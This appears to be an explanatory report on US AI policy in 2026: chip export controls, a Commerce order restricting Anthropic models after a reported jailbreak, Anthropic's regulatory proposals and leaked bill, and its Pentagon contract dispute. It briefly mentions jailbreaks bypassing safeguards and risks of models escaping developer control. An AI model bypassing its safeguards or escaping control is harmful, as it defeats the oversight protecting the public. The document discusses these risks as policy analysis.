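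Mueller's evidence supports the case for sales less than he suggests. If Beijing steers companies away from Nvidia even when they are allowed to buy, American sales won't keep China dependent. Rhodium reached much the same conclusion about the H20 decision, that the hope of keeping China on American technology conflicts with Beijing's own policy. The 2024 fund was also the third of its kind, and China set up the first in 2014, long before the Biden controls. The controls probably sped up China's effort to make its own chips, but lifting them now would be unlikely to end it.

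The remaining benefit of controls is time, and its value depends on how fast AI is improving. A Brookings commentary defended the H200 decision by arguing that AI progress had plateaued, so strict limits would deprive American suppliers of a huge market for little gain. AI has advanced rapidly since then, which undermines that premise and makes even a year or two of delay more valuable. On this question the board has the stronger argument, provided that the controls keep chips out of China.

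### Smuggling, Nvidia and enforcement

That became harder to assume in November 2026, when Huang resigned from Nvidia after reports of a relationship with the head of Megaspeed, a Singapore-registered company. American officials suspect Megaspeed's head of working for Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed had imported more than $4.6 billion of Nvidia chips, according to Forster, and allegedly helped Chinese companies evade the controls.

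The board responded with several editorials. The first, "Of Course Jensen Huang Had to Go," argued that the "deep state" in question was China's, not America's, according to *Media Monitor*. The November 18 article that Forster quotes treated the affair as secondary and argued that the real problem was that Nvidia "seems to have looked the other way" while its chips went to China. It also defended the controls, saying that Congress had given the Commerce Department this power "for a good reason" and that if Huang could ignore them, everybody would think they could too.

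When Trump claimed credit for Huang's reinstatement on November 23, the board called his role "a political bailout," according to Raw Story's *Trump's 'political bailout' of ally unmasks the real reason he admires* (2026). The Justice Department had been investigating, and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened an accounting probe. The board inferred that Trump had assured Nvidia it would escape punishment for possible violations of export or securities law. Political Wire's *Nvidia and Trump's State Capitalism* (2026) quotes its conclusion that Trump was "signaling that export controls are notional." The quoted passages offer no direct evidence that Trump gave such an assurance. The board's objection resembles its earlier one to the H20 payment, because a president who can waive the rules for a favored company can also charge for the waiver.

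Later that month, in "Nvidia and Failing U.S. Export Controls," the board said Congress should investigate new reports on Chinese access to high-end American chips, according to *Media Monitor*. A year earlier, it had argued that the controls were working well enough.

Other conservative writers wanted tighter rules. On November 16 the government proposed further limits on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. Stuttaford (2026), in the National Review post *Nvidia*, called the proposal good and overdue news. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accused Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China exploits. Trump complained that the new restrictions were too tough and said he didn't want to insult China just before visiting it. The November 18 article asked how protecting American security could insult anyone.

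Mueller's best point is that controls on computing cannot work without "dragging ever-expanding parts of the digital economy" into them. To stop remote use, a data center in Singapore or Malaysia would have to find out who its customers really are and who backs them. The diffusion rule was meant to address the same leaks through worldwide licensing. The board has called for enforcement, but it has not said in any known editorial how much regulation of third countries it would accept to get it.

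### The June 2026 control on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export law to finished AI models. Anthropic, which had been under a federal ban since February, received a letter that day ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had announced three days earlier. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

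Export law can apply inside the United States because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's home country. An American company may need a license to show a blueprint to a foreign engineer in the next office. The June letter applied this idea to the use of a model. Anthropic needed a license before foreign nationals could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump's Anthropic Restrictions May Be Illegal* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably identify its foreign users, so it shut off both models for everyone.

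Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or bypass its safeguards. In a statement quoted in Daring Fireball's *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the company said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The Cato Institute (2026) traced the concern to Amazon researchers who had probed the model, and cited the security executive Katie Moussouris, who considered such information far more valuable to defenders than to attackers. Even if the danger was greater than Anthropic thought, restricting access by nationality was a poor way to limit it, because American criminals could use a jailbreak just as effectively.

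The legal basis is also uncertain. A company that sends model weights abroad has clearly transferred technology, but a user who types a prompt receives only a reply, and the model stays on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called it unsettled whether the provider has then exported anything. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export law because it targeted the mere use of a model. Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear. Only ten days earlier, Trump's order on voluntary testing had disclaimed any mandate for licensing.

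The shutdown lasted less than three weeks. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions but did not mention Fable 5, according to a Semafor report quoted in Daring Fireball's *White House Grants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Model to 100+ U.S. Institutions* (2026). Semafor's reporters saw the letter as the start of government control over the release of frontier models. By July 2 both models were available again, Fortune (2026) reported.

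The board has no known editorial on the June directive. Its chip editorials are a poor guide to what it would think, because they defend a long-established power to keep hardware from China, while the directive relied on a disputed power and also cut off American customers.

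## Anthropic's campaign for regulation and its conflict with the government

The Journal's editorial board defended Anthropic in February 2026, when President Trump banned the company's products from federal contracts. In September the board was suspicious of AI executives who called for a slowdown, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These positions are compatible, because a person can doubt a company's motives for seeking regulation and still object when the government punishes it.

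### What Anthropic has asked for

Anthropic's requests became much more ambitious over about eighteen months. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years*, Amodei wrote in the New York Times in June 2025 that the moratorium on state AI laws was "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for federal transparency standards instead. The company then backed California's SB 53. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei still advised governments to "intervene as surgically as possible." Frazier (2026) welcomed that principle in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*.

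By June 2026 Amodei wanted the government to have legal power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He wrote that models that could barely program four years earlier now did most of the coding at the leading AI companies.

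On September 12 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier," which called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed the same day, according to *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026).

A second essay, on November 30, set out five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described them:

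- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using a new one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, its internal use or its training.
- Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators roughly the access that its employees have.
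- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors.
- Legislation would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei would combine these rules with tight controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the administration to veto anything they pass. Terry (2026) wrote in the National Review article *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic."

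### The September 2026 editorial

The board's editorial responding to the slowdown calls appeared by September 20. The only known account of it is a short summary in *Media Monitor*. According to that summary, the editorial argued that such calls from competing chief executives deserve skepticism and that their warnings of an existential threat to humanity may be self-interested, but granted that there is reason for caution about the technology. No known editorial discusses the November essay or Anthropic's lobbying for a particular bill.

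Executives could gain from such warnings, because saying that a product might end humanity also advertises its power. A slowdown could also save the companies money, because each spends heavily on new models partly to keep up with the others. In most industries, competitors who agreed to hold back better products would look like a cartel, so a free-market editorial page has good reason to be wary.

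The agreement among the three executives is ambiguous evidence. Altman and Musk compete with Amodei and could have gained by calling him an alarmist, which suggests that they share his fear. But they would also have agreed if all three companies stood to benefit from a truce. A self-interested warning can still be true, so the executives' motives are a reason to look for evidence from people who don't work for them. The board's concession about caution allows for that.

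Critics outside the Journal's board have made the accusation more bluntly. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. In August 2026 he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI," referring to the state driver's license offices notorious for long lines. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued in the Washington Examiner that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company needs AI to remain an oligopoly.

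### Does the capture argument fit SB 53?

SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, is a good test of the claim that the company wants regulation to keep out new competitors. The law's $500 million revenue threshold covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A startup below the threshold escapes the main duties even if it trains a frontier model, so the law seems poorly suited to that purpose.

Anthropic gives the same reply. Amodei cites SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which has the same revenue threshold, as evidence that Anthropic tried to "minimize collateral damage" to smaller companies. As Frazier noted, startups dispute that the exemption spares them. They could be right if, for example, large customers start to expect the same safety documents from every supplier.

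Among the companies the law covers, the burden is heavier for smaller ones than for large ones like Google. If writing the protocols and reporting incidents cost $5 million a year, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a fast-growing rival that has just reached $500 million, but only 0.01 percent for a company with $50 billion. Still, 1 percent of revenue is unlikely to decide who survives in an industry where a single training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic also gained little from the law binding its main competitors, since most of them already published safety plans.

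The capture argument is weak against SB 53 but stronger against the November principles. Mandatory testing and embedded evaluators would cost far more than publishing a plan, and a large company could absorb the delay more easily than a small one. An industry-wide speed limit could also keep the leaders ahead if it held every company to the same rate of progress. Amodei's waiting period would instead slow the leader first, because it would restrict whichever company had the most capable new model. Whether the speed limit protected Anthropic would depend on which version Congress wrote.

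Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, both of which Amodei has requested, would directly hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, which sell cheaper models. The board supports chip controls too, so it evidently doesn't think a policy is wrong merely because Anthropic would profit from it.

Amodei responds more broadly that voluntary restraint cannot work, because a single company that abandoned it could endanger the public. He says Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models. According to Stanton, the company also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. A two-month delay puts Anthropic at a disadvantage when competitors release models every few months, so it is some evidence of sincerity, though only the company's word supports the stated reason.

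People who worry about regulatory capture can still support regulation. In the New Republic article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) called Trump "a fool" for saying that no regulation was needed, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. On this view, Congress should write rules without letting the companies draft them.

### The leaked federal bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted and been circulating in Congress. AI safety advocates, who are usually the company's allies, attacked the bill. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described a company with a reputation for promoting safety that was suddenly on the defensive.

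The draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have had to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency or official could have suspended a model. Independent evaluators would have registered with the department and checked the companies' models. A company could have paid its own evaluator if the payment didn't depend on the result, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

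Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The journalist Shakeel Hashim called Anthropic's version weaker because it made it harder to block models and set no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Bullock's objection is serious, because a company that chooses and pays its own inspector can hire a lenient one even if the fee doesn't depend on the verdict.

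The draft would also have preempted state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents are the core of SB 53, so Anthropic was apparently proposing to override much of a law it had supported a year earlier. This was not quite a reversal, because Amodei had objected to a moratorium that offered no federal standard in place of the state laws, and this draft did offer one. But the federal standard had to be at least as good as the laws it replaced, and the critics thought it wasn't. Anthropic told lawmakers that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, but this did not address the critics' complaints about evaluators and blocking.

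Amodei's November essay was closer to the critics' views on both subjects. He asked for testing by government agencies or organizations they license, and for a power to block any model that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public." Anthropic may have changed its mind in six weeks, or it may ask for more in public than in its private lobbying. A revised bill would help show which explanation is right.

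Free-market critics such as Sacks feared a form of regulatory capture in which rules would be so burdensome that only Anthropic and its largest rivals could comply with them. Safety advocates were more worried that weak rules would protect those companies from stricter ones. The leaked draft is closer to what the safety advocates feared.

Anthropic also had a less cynical reason to want limits on the government's power. The Commerce Department's letter of June 12 had led the company to shut off two models without a court hearing. The draft required a court petition, which would have made such an order much harder to issue. The November essay called for a process that avoided "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls." By then the company had also spent most of the year fighting the Pentagon.

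### The dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control.

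In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the language. Amodei refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), whose timeline draws on a later court opinion. Amodei said Anthropic would prefer to continue the work with its two safeguards in place, but would help move it to another provider if the Pentagon wanted to leave.

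On February 27 Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced a supply-chain risk designation, a label that bars a supplier from defense work. He went further, declaring that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic." Duffy pointed out in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that the United States and Israel began bombing Iran hours later with the help of Anthropic's tools. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove the tools.

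### What the board said about the ban

The board published its editorial the same day, with "China wins" in the headline. It began by conceding much of the Pentagon's case. Raw Story's *'Needless display of brute punishment'* (2026) quotes the editorial as saying that the Pentagon was "within its rights to stop working with the company," because elected and politically accountable officials are responsible for military missions. In what it called an imperfect analogy, the board said a company can't sell the military a missile "and then haggle about acceptable targets."

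The board objected to Trump's subsequent ban on Anthropic. It thought the administration had escalated "a modest dispute" over military AI into a self-defeating display of force that would hurt the Pentagon and other agencies, according to AlterNet's *'China wins'* (2026). The board argued that the armed forces needed all the AI help they could get and that China wasn't far behind, so the People's Liberation Army was "the winner of the Anthropic ban." It also speculated that Elon Musk might be pleased, since the ban could create an opening for his Grok models.

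The board also defended Anthropic's patriotism. It noted that the company said it had given up revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and had been willing to help the military in combat, work that most of Silicon Valley had shunned a decade earlier. AlterNet read the editorial as approving of Anthropic's two prohibitions, but the quoted passages don't support that reading, and the missile analogy suggests the board disapproved.

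The editorial's claims about military harm are plausible but somewhat overstated. A senior defense official had told Axios that removing Anthropic's tools would be "an enormous pain in the ass," so the switch was clearly disruptive. But OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal shortly after the ban, and the military kept access to frontier models. The disruption helped the People's Liberation Army only to the extent that it slowed American forces, and the editorial's quoted passages don't show how much it slowed them. Duffy made a better argument about China. The government had designated no Chinese AI company a supply-chain risk, so American defense contractors now faced more regulatory risk from using Claude than from using a Chinese model.

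The argument about political coercion is much stronger. The same official said the Pentagon would "make sure they pay a price for forcing our hand like this." That describes a punishment, whereas a security measure would aim only to remove the danger. The Pentagon could have accepted the orderly exit Amodei had already offered. Barring contractors from all business with Anthropic protected military systems no more than that exit would have, but it warned other suppliers against refusing the government's terms.

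### The Pentagon's answer

The Pentagon held that the law sets the limits on military force and surveillance, and that suppliers should not add their own. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, Eastman (2026) summarized the central point, that the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. This concern is stronger for AI than the missile analogy suggests, because a manufacturer has no control over a missile after delivery, while an AI company keeps updating its model and could change what the model will do, perhaps during a war.

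This is a good reason to choose another supplier, and possibly to keep Claude out of contractors' military work too. It doesn't explain a government-wide ban, since the Pentagon's operational needs have little bearing on whether a civilian agency may use Claude. The OpenAI deal also weakens the argument. OpenAI said its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, which is close to the limits Anthropic had wanted. Duffy noted that OpenAI could enforce these limits only by ending the contract, which Anthropic had assumed it was also free to do. Duffy thought Congress should set the rules for AI in war and surveillance, rather than the two sides settling them in a contract.

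### The court rulings

The Pentagon made its formal designation on March 3 under two laws, a defense procurement law known as Section 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each law in a different court. Both laws responded to threats from foreign adversaries' companies, such as China's Huawei and Russia's Kaspersky.

Anthropic won the case over Section 3252. In late March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the designation and called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation," as quoted in Association of Defense Communities' *Anthropic AI Ban Deemed Illegal by Judge* (2026). The Pentagon remained free to use other contractors, according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*, so Lin drew much the same line as the board between dropping a supplier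 and punishing it. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on every claim except the one that Trump had exceeded his authority. The order under the 2018 law still stood, and a week later, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026), Pentagon official Emil Michael insisted that the company was still a designated risk.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld that order on September 25 by 2 to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorized national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate." The 2018 law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that someone will "sabotage,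 maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that the definition requires bad intent. The majority held that "manipulate" can mean to control skillfully, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it."

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was targeting "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from the technology trade association CCIA, agreed with her and warned that the ruling could turn an openly negotiated contract term into a security threat. Henderson's reading seems better because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts, and a buyer can refuse a restriction that the supplier discloses in a contract.

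The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work, a much narrower restriction than Hegseth's original ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. In October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.
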